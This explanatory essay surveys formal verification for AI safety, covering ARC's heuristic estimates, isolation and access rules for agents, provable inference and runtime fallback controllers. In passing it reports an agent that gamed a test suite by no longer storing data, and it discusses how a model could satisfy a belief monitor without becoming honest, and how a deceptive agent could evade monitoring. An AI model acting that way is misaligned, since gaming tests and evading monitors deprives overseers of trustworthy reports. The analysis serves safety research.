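Local proofs, like those in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* about GPT-2's attention heads, can be useful even though they don't bound a model's accuracy. In a small test model, the usual method for choosing which of two heads to delete picked the one the model needed to withstand small changes to its input.

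### Estimates without certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the original experiment, concluded that proofs about large networks will not work. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that a proof must rule out every accidental interaction between parts of the network, and that proving something has no pattern is very hard. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

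ARC would instead assume that there is no pattern until someone finds one, an idea that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. In the example with 10,000 errors, ARC would treat the signs as random and estimate a total of about 1, rather than allow for 100. For the transformers that pick the largest number, this kind of estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But it can be too high or too low, and a newly discovered pattern can overturn it.

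The strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any input. They start with the average and spread of the inputs, then work out how each layer changes these and other statistics. For a network with n neurons per layer and an acceptable error of ε, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

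Mechanistic estimation could matter for safety when the events of concern are rare. A million random inputs will probably not trigger an event with a probability of one in 100 million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithm sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar compute.

The method depends on the weights being random, and training creates patterns it does not track. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. Its researchers also expect they will have to watch a network throughout training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that someone could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no fast analysis of the weights would reveal more than its outputs do.

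Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. In *Returning to ARC*, he concedes that nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6's workings well enough to predict how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems, so the only way to find out is to run the model.

### What a proof about a large transformer would cost

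The formulas in the table can be used to estimate how much computation the proofs would take for a bigger model, such as a one-layer transformer that does the same task with GPT-2's vocabulary (50,257), input length (1,024) and width (768). In the small models, the actual number of operations was about ten times what the formulas give. If the same ratio holds for the bigger model, the cubic proof would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, or two weeks on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ per second. The sub-cubic proof would take about half a minute on the same machine.

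Width has little effect on these totals, while vocabulary size and input length matter far more. Doubling the width doubles the v²d term and quadruples the vd² term, but at this size both terms are less than a thousandth of v²k².

So the computation would be feasible if GPT-2 had one layer and only had to find the largest token. But it has 12 layers. After the first, each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, so the proof can no longer treat each token's contribution separately. If the proof had to consider just two more tokens at a time, the compute required would rise by a factor of 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, to roughly ten million times what was used to train GPT-3. Assuming the worst about those tokens would avoid the extra computation, but the bound would probably fall to zero.

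Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods in AI security, considers the original experiment roughly a negative result. He regards it as the last good chance of formally verifying neural networks in time to matter, and thinks the proofs would take far too much computation for real models. He mistakenly describes the computation as barely sub-cubic in the model's width, when the cubic term comes from the vocabulary. His conclusion still seems right for anyone who wants guarantees about a deployed language model. No one has produced a proof for a model of useful size that both takes little computation and gives a tight bound.

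Other researchers value the proofs as a way to grade explanations. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models. A good explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. The best evidence for this view comes from the networks that combine rearrangements, where researchers found gaps in their own explanation after proofs failed. A poor score is harder to interpret, because a correct explanation can still get a bound of zero if the proof makes wasteful assumptions.

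These two judgements are compatible, because a method can be good at exposing a bad explanation of a small network and still be unable to certify a large one.

AI models can now write long formal arguments easily, but this helps little here because the main obstacle is the calculation. Gross and colleagues wrote each argument once and reused it for all 151 models, because it holds for any weights, but the calculation has to run again for every new set of weights. The brute-force argument for 20 numbers takes one sentence to write, but its calculation would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations. AI could help more by finding mechanisms that people have missed, since a better explanation can shorten the calculation.

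## Proving the software around a model, and the outputs it produces

None of the proofs about small transformers would help a company that wants a large language model to run its payroll this year. The company can instead leave the network unproved and prove something about the ordinary programs that act on its output. Such a theorem has this form:

*For every output y that the model could produce, the surrounding system has property φ when it receives y.*

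Retraining the model doesn't affect the theorem, because the weights do not appear in it. But φ can only cover what the surrounding software controls, such as which files change and which payments leave the bank.

### Isolating the agent's program

For an operating-system kernel such as seL4, the most useful theorem is integrity, meaning that a program can change only what a written access policy allows it to change. The policy might let the payroll agent's program change only its own memory and a buffer it shares with the payment program. seL4 and its proofs are public, so users don't have to repeat the 11 person-years of proof, but they still have to choose a sensible policy and set up the machine to match it.

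Graphics processors, which large models run on, complicate this because they can read and write main memory directly, without executing any of the instructions that the proof describes. seL4's proofs assume that such devices are switched off or that the software driving them is trustworthy. A company that rents its model from a provider can largely avoid the problem on its own machines, where the agent's program only exchanges text with the provider and runs tools, but the provider still has to deal with it. The integrity theorem also doesn't stop information leaking through timing.

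Isolation does not make the agent's program correct either. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an attempt to find bugs in the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building such programs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had the model Opus 5.5 formalize the toolkit, mostly in Lean. This produced 16 sets of fixes, some for race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is now correct. Anthropic's no-crash theorems offer a narrower but firmer guarantee for the libraries that read files on the agent's behalf.

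### Protecting the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers encrypt the weights. A verified library such as EverCrypt comes with a theorem that its code computes exactly the function in the published standard, for every key and every message. The theorem rules out programming mistakes, but it doesn't show that the cipher is hard to break. Cryptographers believe that only because many people have tried to break it and failed. Encryption protects the weights only in storage and in transit, because a machine has to decrypt them to run the model.

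Developers therefore need to control which machines receive the key. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs outlined in June 2025, and which Anthropic called "just a sketch". The scheme uses a security chip that keeps a running fingerprint, h, of everything the machine loads as it starts. Before each piece of software runs, the chip replaces h with H(h, s), where s is the fingerprint of that software and H is a function whose output nobody can force to a chosen value. If any piece differs from the approved version, the final h differs too, and a key server does not release the key. Google uses a similar rule for the servers in its Private AI Compute service.

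The key server's rule would be easy to specify, since the server only has to check for a genuine report of an approved h before releasing the key. But if the approved software has a bug, a machine running it will still report the approved value every time. This kind of check, called attestation, also requires users to trust the hardware. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that it depends on the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side channels.

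### Access rules for tools

Even a perfectly isolated agent can pay the wrong person if it has access to the payment system. The company therefore needs rules about individual requests, which it can write in Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed for this purpose. Programmers usually scatter such rules through an application's code, as The Stack explains in an article recommending Cedar for AI agents. With Cedar, the application sends each request to a small separate engine, which returns "allow" or "deny".

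A Cedar rule either permits or forbids some class of requests. For example, one rule could permit the payroll agent to pay people up to their monthly salary, and another could forbid payments to anyone who has left. AWS built a model of the language in Lean over six months and proved its main security properties, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. One is that a request succeeds only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

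That property can be misleading, because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Ignoring a faulty "permit" rule is harmless, but ignoring a faulty "forbid" rule can let a request through. Suppose the second payroll rule reads a field called "status", and some old records have no such field. For those people the rule fails, Cedar ignores it, and the first rule permits the payment. Cedar has a validator to catch such mistakes, and AWS's *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) states the theorem behind it. If the rules pass validation against a schema, which describes what each kind of record contains, and the data fit the schema, then evaluating a request never produces a type error. The application has to make sure that the data fit.

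These theorems are about the Lean model, but customers use an engine written in Rust. According to Cedar's security documentation, developers connect the two by differential testing, which runs both on the same automatically generated requests and compares the answers. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports that, while the model was still written in Dafny, another verification language, this testing found 25 bugs and failed proof attempts found four. Both methods are necessary because proofs about the model cannot expose mistakes that are only in the engine, and differential testing misses any that the two share.

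Proof can also help people write the rules. Suppose someone adds a rule that permits expense payments of up to £200 to anyone with a bank account on file. A tool can turn the old and new rules into formulas and use an SMT solver to look for a request that the new rules allow but the old ones refused. The solver might return a £150 payment to someone who left in March. If it finds no such request, none exists, provided the translation is right. Subtle translation errors are hard to catch by testing, so *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for building these tools in Lean and proving their answers correct.

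The engine can't help if the application doesn't call it or gives it the wrong data. It also evaluates each request separately, so a limit on the month's total payments works only if the application keeps a running total and includes it in each request. A rule that permits payments up to a person's salary also permits underpayment, so Cedar will correctly allow the agent to pay everyone half their salary.

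### Proving which model answered

A company that rents a model usually tests it first, but it cannot tell whether the provider later switches to a cheaper one. The replies may look perfectly competent. Provable inference addresses this. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and attaches a proof to each reply. The proof establishes that

*there are weights W that match the fingerprint, and the model with weights W gives this reply to this prompt.*

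The proof must also keep W secret, because the weights are a developer's most valuable property.

The customer can check such a claim without repeating the model's work, because checking a large matrix multiplication takes much less arithmetic than doing it. Suppose someone claims that AB = C for n × n matrices. The checker picks a random row of numbers r and tests whether (rA)B = rC. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, while the test takes about 3n², which is over 3,000 times fewer when n = 10,000. If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. If each number in r is picked from about two billion possible values, and the arithmetic wraps around at a suitable prime, the chance of missing an error is at most about one in two billion.

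This test requires the checker to know A and B, so it does not work directly for secret weights. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights. They also use random challenges, but apply them to encoded values that the prover has already committed to. A hash function generates the challenges from the prover's own messages, so the prover can't choose convenient ones and the customer doesn't need to take part.

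In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype of this kind. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

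| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Model size | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed on one H100 processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Processor time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times as much |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one |
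| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, once per 16 million requests |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one earlier system had managed such a proof for this model, but it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens at its top speed, which requires batches of 24 requests. Each batch takes almost four minutes, while a single request on its own takes about a minute.

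Proving outputs costs a modest amount of money despite the large overhead. Proving a million tokens takes about 2.5 hours on one H100, or less than $8 if the processor rents for $3 an hour. A provider could also prove only a random sample of its replies. At 94 times the normal computation, proving one request in 100 would nearly double the total. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of requests, checking 300 random requests would miss this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sampling works only if the provider has to record every reply before learning which ones it must prove.

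The 1,024-token limit is a more serious obstacle. It is less than two pages of text, and an agent that reads documents and runs tools can easily use a hundred times as much.

FlashProve is itself partly verified. Claude helped build it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, including soundness, which means that a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. The team also wrote a slow checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The faster checker, written in C++, gave the same results on every test. But Pogorelec says the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

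Nobody has verified the program that produces the proofs. This hardly matters to the customer, because soundness holds even if that program is malicious. It matters more to the provider, because the theorem that proofs reveal nothing about the weights applies only if the program follows the protocol.

Song raises a different objection. FlashProve's proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers serve models in floating-point arithmetic. The two versions usually agree, but if two possible next words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then differs. In that case, an honest provider couldn't prove the reply it sent. Song's alternative checks the floating-point calculation itself, within an allowance for rounding, and accepts a reply if only a limited fraction of the work falls outside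 that allowance.

If the weights are public, customers can get similar assurance with far less computation. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the Llama model of that name) describes a system in which the provider does the matrix multiplications and the customer's computer does everything else. The customer checks each result by looking at a few entries. Checking 100 entries out of 16,384 would usually miss a single wrong one, so the system first encodes the result so that any error spreads over many entries. If every error changes at least a fifth of them, a check of 100 random entries will miss it only about once in five billion tries. The provider does almost no extra work. With this system, a laptop that could not run Llama 4 on its own generated 7 to 15 checked tokens per second.

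Merbaum and colleagues compare this with the 58.8 seconds FlashProve takes to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair because FlashProve proves all the tokens in a request together, so a short prompt with a long reply should take about as long.

A proof from either system shows which computation produced a reply, but not whether the reply is any good. The proof would be just as valid if the reply recommended paying someone who left in March. Such proofs are mainly useful for safety because they can show that other evidence applies. If an outside evaluator has tested a model thoroughly, the results are relevant to customers only if they get the same model, which FlashProve could establish. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, though it describes the work so far as "intermediate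 progress".

### Checking each output

For some tasks, users can check the answer itself. The user writes a specification, the model supplies a program together with a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the pair. If the checker is sound, every accepted program meets the specification, however the model produced it. This idea, called proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s, when the aim was to run untrusted programs safely.

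Since a rejected proof does no harm, a model's success rate measures only how often the method delivers anything at all.

In 2025, AI models seldom managed to prove that code met its specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean. One task is to write a function that removes the entry at position k from a list. The specification requires k to be a valid position, the result to be one entry shorter, the entries before k to be unchanged and every later entry to have moved up one place. OpenAI's o3, the best general model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but a valid proof for only 4.9%. CLEVER, another benchmark from 2025, has 161 problems in which the model must also write the specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person.

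By 2026 models were much better at this kind of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of the Lean part of Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, in which the model must write both the code and the proof from a specification.

| Benchmark | What the model had to produce | Model and effort | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | o3, one attempt | 4.9% |
| VERINA | Proof | Goedel Prover V2, one attempt | 11.2% |
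| VERINA | Proof | Best result with 64 rounds of feedback from Lean | 20.1% |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proofs | Best result at release | 1 of 161 |
| Bursuc and colleagues' | Code and proof | GPT-5.4, 50 calls to the model | 95.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the trend fits the much larger proofs that Claude and Google's AlphaProof Code completed in 2026. The VERINA results also show that repeated attempts were not enough, because some tasks were beyond the models of 2025. If every attempt at every task had an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. All these benchmarks consist of small, self-contained programs, with a median of nine lines of code in VERINA, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can verify a large system without help.

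Specifications were harder to get right than code. In VERINA, o3 wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong in only 52.3% of cases. A person therefore still has to approve the specification, as in the larger projects.

The method suits tasks whose requirement is short and exact, even if the solution is long. Examples are sorting, compression, arithmetic circuits, and rewriting a program to run faster without changing its results. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test. Requiring a proof that every saved record survives a restart would have ruled that out. Lorica suggests that proofs could speed up development, because an agent can try drastic changes to a program like the verified zlib and keep any that it can still prove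 correct.

Some outputs don't need a formal proof because an ordinary program can check them. If a payroll agent proposes a list of payments, a short program can confirm that every current employee appears exactly once and that each amount matches the salary table, and this program is small enough to verify formally. No comparable program exists for a letter explaining a pay cut, because nobody can state exactly what makes such a letter accurate and considerate.

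### Falling back to a simpler controller

A moving machine often can't wait for a proof of each action. Engineers can instead pair an unproved controller with a simple verified one that takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. This is called runtime assurance, or the simplex architecture.

Take a self-driving car whose speed is v, at a distance d from a stationary obstacle. A neural network drives, and a monitor checks the situation every T seconds. The engine can accelerate the car by at most a, and the brakes can slow it by at least b. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The car then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it needs (v + aT)²/2b to stop. The monitor may leave the network in control only if

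d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b.

Suppose v is 20 metres per second, T is 0.1 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared and b is 5. The right-hand side is then 2.0 + 40.8, so the brakes must take over as soon as the obstacle is less than 42.8 metres away.

The proof works by induction and requires no knowledge of the network. If the car can stop in time now and the monitor leaves the network in control, the inequality guarantees that the car can still stop in time at the next check. If the monitor intervenes, the brakes stop the car. In general, the system stays safe if it starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, and the monitor always switches to that controller before the unproved one can take the system out of such states.

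The car's safety then depends on the numbers in the world model. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, it can hit the obstacle at almost 13 metres per second. Engineers can assume the worst road they expect, but the brakes then take over at 70 metres even on dry days, which makes the car less useful. The monitor also has to measure d correctly, which is difficult if another neural network estimates it from camera images.

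A well-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014 to protect pilots, who can lose consciousness in tight turns. In this case, the pilot is the unproved controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back. It has saved several lives, though engineers established its reliability largely by simulation and flight testing, without a formal proof of the whole system.

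The British research agency ARIA has funded work on a more general "gatekeeper" for AI systems. But for many tasks that companies give to language models, it is hard to say what the simple controller should do. A car can brake, but a payroll system that stops leaves everyone unpaid. The controller could repeat last month's payments, which would be easy to verify, but it would also pay people who had just left the company.

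## What cannot be proved while the requirement is informal

The rule "No payment may exceed a month's salary" takes a few minutes to write in logic, but "Don't mislead the staff about their pay" is much harder. A better theorem prover doesn't help with the second rule until someone has formalized it. Critics of formal verification raised a version of this problem about ordinary programs in the 1970s.

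### An old dispute about programs

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians need more than a proof to trust a theorem. They trust it because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work, where a mistake would probably come to light. According to the paper, nobody does this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. The three also thought that programs change too often for proofs to keep up, and that the specifications of real programs are too complicated to get right.

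Proof checkers have largely answered the first objection, because people no longer have to read the proofs. They still scrutinise the kernel, which is how they found Lean's bugs in 2026, and that work benefits every proof the kernel checks. The seL4 team answered the second objection by keeping its proofs up to date for years, though this took considerable effort. The worry about specifications has held up best, as shown by the bugs that Intel's Core i7 proof missed.

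James Fetzer made a more philosophical argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, so a proof can only be about a model of the machine. Only observation can show whether the machine behaves as the model assumes. Several computer scientists protested to the journal that nobody in the field believed otherwise.

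Fetzer was right that a proof about a model of a computer can't guarantee how the physical machine will behave, as Spectre and row-hammer later showed. But his argument doesn't establish how often such models are wrong, and it applies equally to the calculations used to design a bridge. The models have been accurate enough for proofs to prevent many bugs, as random testing of CompCert showed.

Avra Cohn, who worked on proofs about a British microprocessor called Viper, argued in 1989 that a proof relates one description to another, and that neither a physical chip nor a designer's intention is a description. This leaves a gap between the model and the machine, and another between the specification and the intention. Engineers can narrow the first by measuring the machine. To narrow the second, they have to find out what people want, and for many of the things people want from AI, nobody has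 a description to start from.

### Recognising pedestrians

Let f be a network that receives a camera image x and answers either "pedestrian" or "clear". A first attempt at the requirement is:

*For every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian".*

A specification might require a network to answer "pedestrian" whenever an image shows a pedestrian. A network that always gives that answer would satisfy it, so the specification must also rule out the answer when the image shows no pedestrian. More seriously, "shows a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixels. If it had one, the developers could have programmed it directly instead of training a network.

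They could instead use a simulator, R, that draws an image from a list of numbers s describing the street, the light and everyone present:

*For every scene s in S, f(R(s)) = "pedestrian" exactly when s contains a person within 50 metres.*

This is a real specification, like the one for the taxiing aircraft, though a busy street might need thousands of inputs instead of four.

The property is also false as written. Suppose someone within 50 metres is completely hidden behind a van. The image is the same as if nobody were there, so no network can be right about both scenes. The developers could count only people who are at least 20% visible, but that would exclude a child starting to step out from between parked cars, which is one of the cases that matter most.

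A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how much can depend on the category. An Uber self-driving test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the system had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

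Developers can avoid the word "pedestrian" by requiring the car to be able to stop before any obstacle, as the braking rule for the simplex architecture does. That requirement is precise, but a car that obeys it will also brake for plastic bags. If the developers exempt harmless objects, they must define "harmless object", which is no easier than defining "pedestrian".

### A wrong answer can be robust

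Local robustness doesn't require a definition of the correct output because it only compares a network's outputs with one another, which is partly why researchers study it so much. If an image x₀ shows a child in the road and f(x₀) is "clear", a proof of robustness at x₀ guarantees that the network gives the same wrong output for every nearby image, and a network that outputs "clear" for every image is robust everywhere.

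Verification competitions usually start from images that the network classifies correctly. A person has labelled what each image shows, and the proof shows that the network gives the same label to the image's neighbours.

Too much robustness can force a mistake. Two photographs of a road at night might be identical except that one includes a distant person in dark clothes, whose pixels differ from the background by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255. If the network is robust to changes of up to 8 levels per pixel around the first photograph, it must give both photographs the same answer about whether a pedestrian is present, so it is wrong about one of them. Choosing how much change the network should tolerate requires knowing how small a change can turn an empty road into an occupied one, which again depends on what "pedestrian" means.

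### Deceiving the user

Suppose a manager asks the payroll agent whether everyone has been paid. One could try to rule out deception with this requirement:

*Every statement in every reply is true.*

Checking in general that an agent's statements are true would take a formal record of all the relevant facts. Even with such a record, truth is the wrong requirement for ruling out deception. If the bank's data contain an error, an agent that repeats them in good faith makes a false statement without deceiving anyone. And if three employees were missing from the payment list, "All 212 payments went through" is true but leaves the manager believing that everyone has been paid. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a widely discussed critique, Andrew Dickson similarly argues that authentic photographs can be extremely misleading out of context, and that it isn't clear whether to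 count them as misinformation.

Perhaps the requirement should concern what the manager ends up believing. Let P(q) be the probability the manager gives to a claim q before the reply, and P(q | r) the probability after reading the reply r:

*For every false claim q, P(q | r) ≤ P(q).*

This rules out the remark about 212 payments, but also honest forecasts. If a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and so raises a listener's estimate from 50% to 70%, the forecaster breaks the rule whenever the day is dry, about three times in ten. The rule also lets an agent stay silent about a mistake it ought to correct. Above all, P describes what happens in a particular person's mind, which nobody can model. Dickson adds that the recipient may post a chatbot's reply online or use it in a speech, so the developers would not know whose minds to model.

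Most definitions of deception involve intent, which suggests a requirement about the agent's own beliefs. Let B(q) be the probability the agent gives to q:

*If the agent asserts q, then B(q) is at least 0.9.*

The agent that repeats the bank's error now passes, as it should. The forecaster does too, because it asserts a 70% chance of rain. But "All 212 payments went through" also passes, because the agent believes it. And no variable in a neural network holds B(q). Researchers can train a second network to estimate a model's beliefs from its internal activity, but a theorem would then be about the estimate rather than the beliefs themselves. If training also rewarded the model for satisfying the estimator, the model might learn to satisfy it without becoming more honest.

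### Helping to cause serious harm

"Do not help cause serious harm" at least has a natural mathematical form. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current plan for a programme she directs at ARIA, suggests an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For an output y and a set of harmful outcomes H, that is

P(H | y) − P(H | nothing) ≤ δ.

Somebody has to define H, and people disagree about which outcomes count as harm. H would presumably include deaths, and perhaps also a bankruptcy or a lost election.

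P has to come from a world model, and that model is hard to write even when only software is involved. During the debate over Dickson's critique, one participant asked how to specify that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. A proof would need an accurate model of every server the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

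The limit δ also has to be extremely small. If a model gives a billion replies a day and δ is one in a billion, the requirement allows up to one additional serious harm per day on average. Reducing that to one per century would take a δ of about 1 in 37 trillion, and nobody can estimate the effects of a conversation with that precision.

A model that refuses every request satisfies the inequality, since refusing is the same as doing nothing. The comparison can also be misleading when doing nothing causes harm. An agent that pays half the staff looks like an improvement, because doing nothing about payroll would leave everyone unpaid.

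A limit on each output can also miss harms that several outputs cause together. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on agents that use tools to carry out transactions. The agents did not reliably complete the whole task safely, even when most of the individually unsafe actions were intercepted.

Developers can replace H with something easier to check, such as a list of dangerous DNA sequences that a model must never print. A program can enforce that list exactly. But a user could ask for a listed sequence in pieces, or ask for a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

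### The case for aiming at the world anyway

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that society will need proofs about physical effects despite these difficulties. They expect powerful AI systems to find and exploit any weakness, so a system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. They say a proof would hold even against such systems, because no amount of intelligence lets an attacker do something mathematically impossible. In their view, AI can find the proofs, and people then need to trust only a simple checker. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area.

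*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) turns this into a general scheme with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. Engineers may know from experience that a gate jams once in 10,000 attempts, which is an ordinary probability. They may know only that a storm will bring between 0 and 400 cubic metres of water per second, with no basis for saying how likely each value is. Researchers call this second kind Knightian uncertainty. The world model is then a set W with one probability distribution for each possible pattern of inflow, and the theorem has the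 form

P_w(overflow) ≤ δ for every w in W.

If u is the chance that the real river behaves in a way that W leaves out, the overall probability of an overflow is at most δ + u. With δ at one in a million and u at 1%, that limit is just over 1%, and proving a smaller δ would barely lower it. Adding larger storms to W makes u smaller but the theorem harder to prove. If W includes a flood that exceeds the capacity of the gates, the theorem is false whatever the AI does.

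### What the critics say, and the replies

Dickson uses a real case to show how far this is from current practice. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. He adds that proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would probably be selling such proofs if they were practical.

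Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that each branch of engineering has models and design rules based on it. He added that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. Another participant answered that the theory is of little practical use here, because someone who knew all of particle physics but had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on approximations that suit one situation, take many of their numbers from experiments, and build in large margins for whatever they have missed.

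Omohundro's point about design is much stronger than the argument about particle physics, which seems beside the point because nobody would calculate a dam's behaviour from quantum theory. A dam with a large spillway is easier to prove safe than one without, just as developers can train a network to be easier to verify. But this works only for things that engineers design, which excludes the people who use a chatbot.

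DNA synthesis has caused the most heated exchanges. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson illustrates the difficulty with a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Storing the data would also be a problem. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up over a million petabytes.

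Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. They assumed that experts, such as a biosafety board, would approve a list of safe sequences, and that the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. A commenter on Dickson's post also complained that Dickson was attacking a grander claim than the one people had made. Omohundro's reply is a good one, because membership of a list is an exact property. But the theorem would not establish that any sequence is harmless. The board would have to judge that, including whether a customer could join several approved pieces into something dangerous. Researchers would also have to wait for the board to review any new sequence they needed.

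Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that world models only move the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality closely enough instead of showing that the AI system is safe. He would rather they listed the ways things could go wrong and asked whether each one is a real concern. Under Ammann's plan, trust does rest on the specifications and assumptions, and people are expected to audit them. The plan also includes checking, while a system runs, whether new observations are consistent with the model. For a dam, a rise in the water level that no inflow in W could produce would show the operators that the theorem no longer applies, perhaps early enough for them to open the gates by hand.

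That seems better than an informal list when the quantities can be measured, since engineers can compare a predicted water level with a real one. It helps less with deception, because an agent that misled its user could leave nothing unusual for a monitor to measure.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the weights of large models are far too complicated for proof. Omohundro agrees about transformers and would instead use a gatekeeper that extends proof-carrying code to physical actions. A third objection concerns "tool AI", which solves problems but takes no actions of its own. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a trivial loop can turn such a tool into an agent, because a user can ask it what action to take next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat. Omohundro accepts that this is easy but draws the opposite conclusion, that networks, laboratories and power stations need provable protection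 because somebody will build the agent.

Dickson expected advanced AI to help with proofs but not with modelling or specifications, at least until it was too late to matter. Omohundro was more hopeful. In 2024 he cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems as well as a PhD mathematician by 2026, and he expected many safety applications to follow. The prediction about theorems came true, and cheap proofs of software have followed. But specifications have lagged, as Dickson expected. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* confirms that translations from plain language into logic still often change the meaning.

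Another of Dickson's objections is weaker now. He wrote that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot know whether a proof concerns the system that is answering, but FlashProve can now establish which committed weights produced a short reply. The objection still holds for physical machines. A proof about a DNA synthesiser gives little assurance unless somebody inspects the machine to confirm that it matches the design, and Ammann lists this kind of problem among those still to solve.

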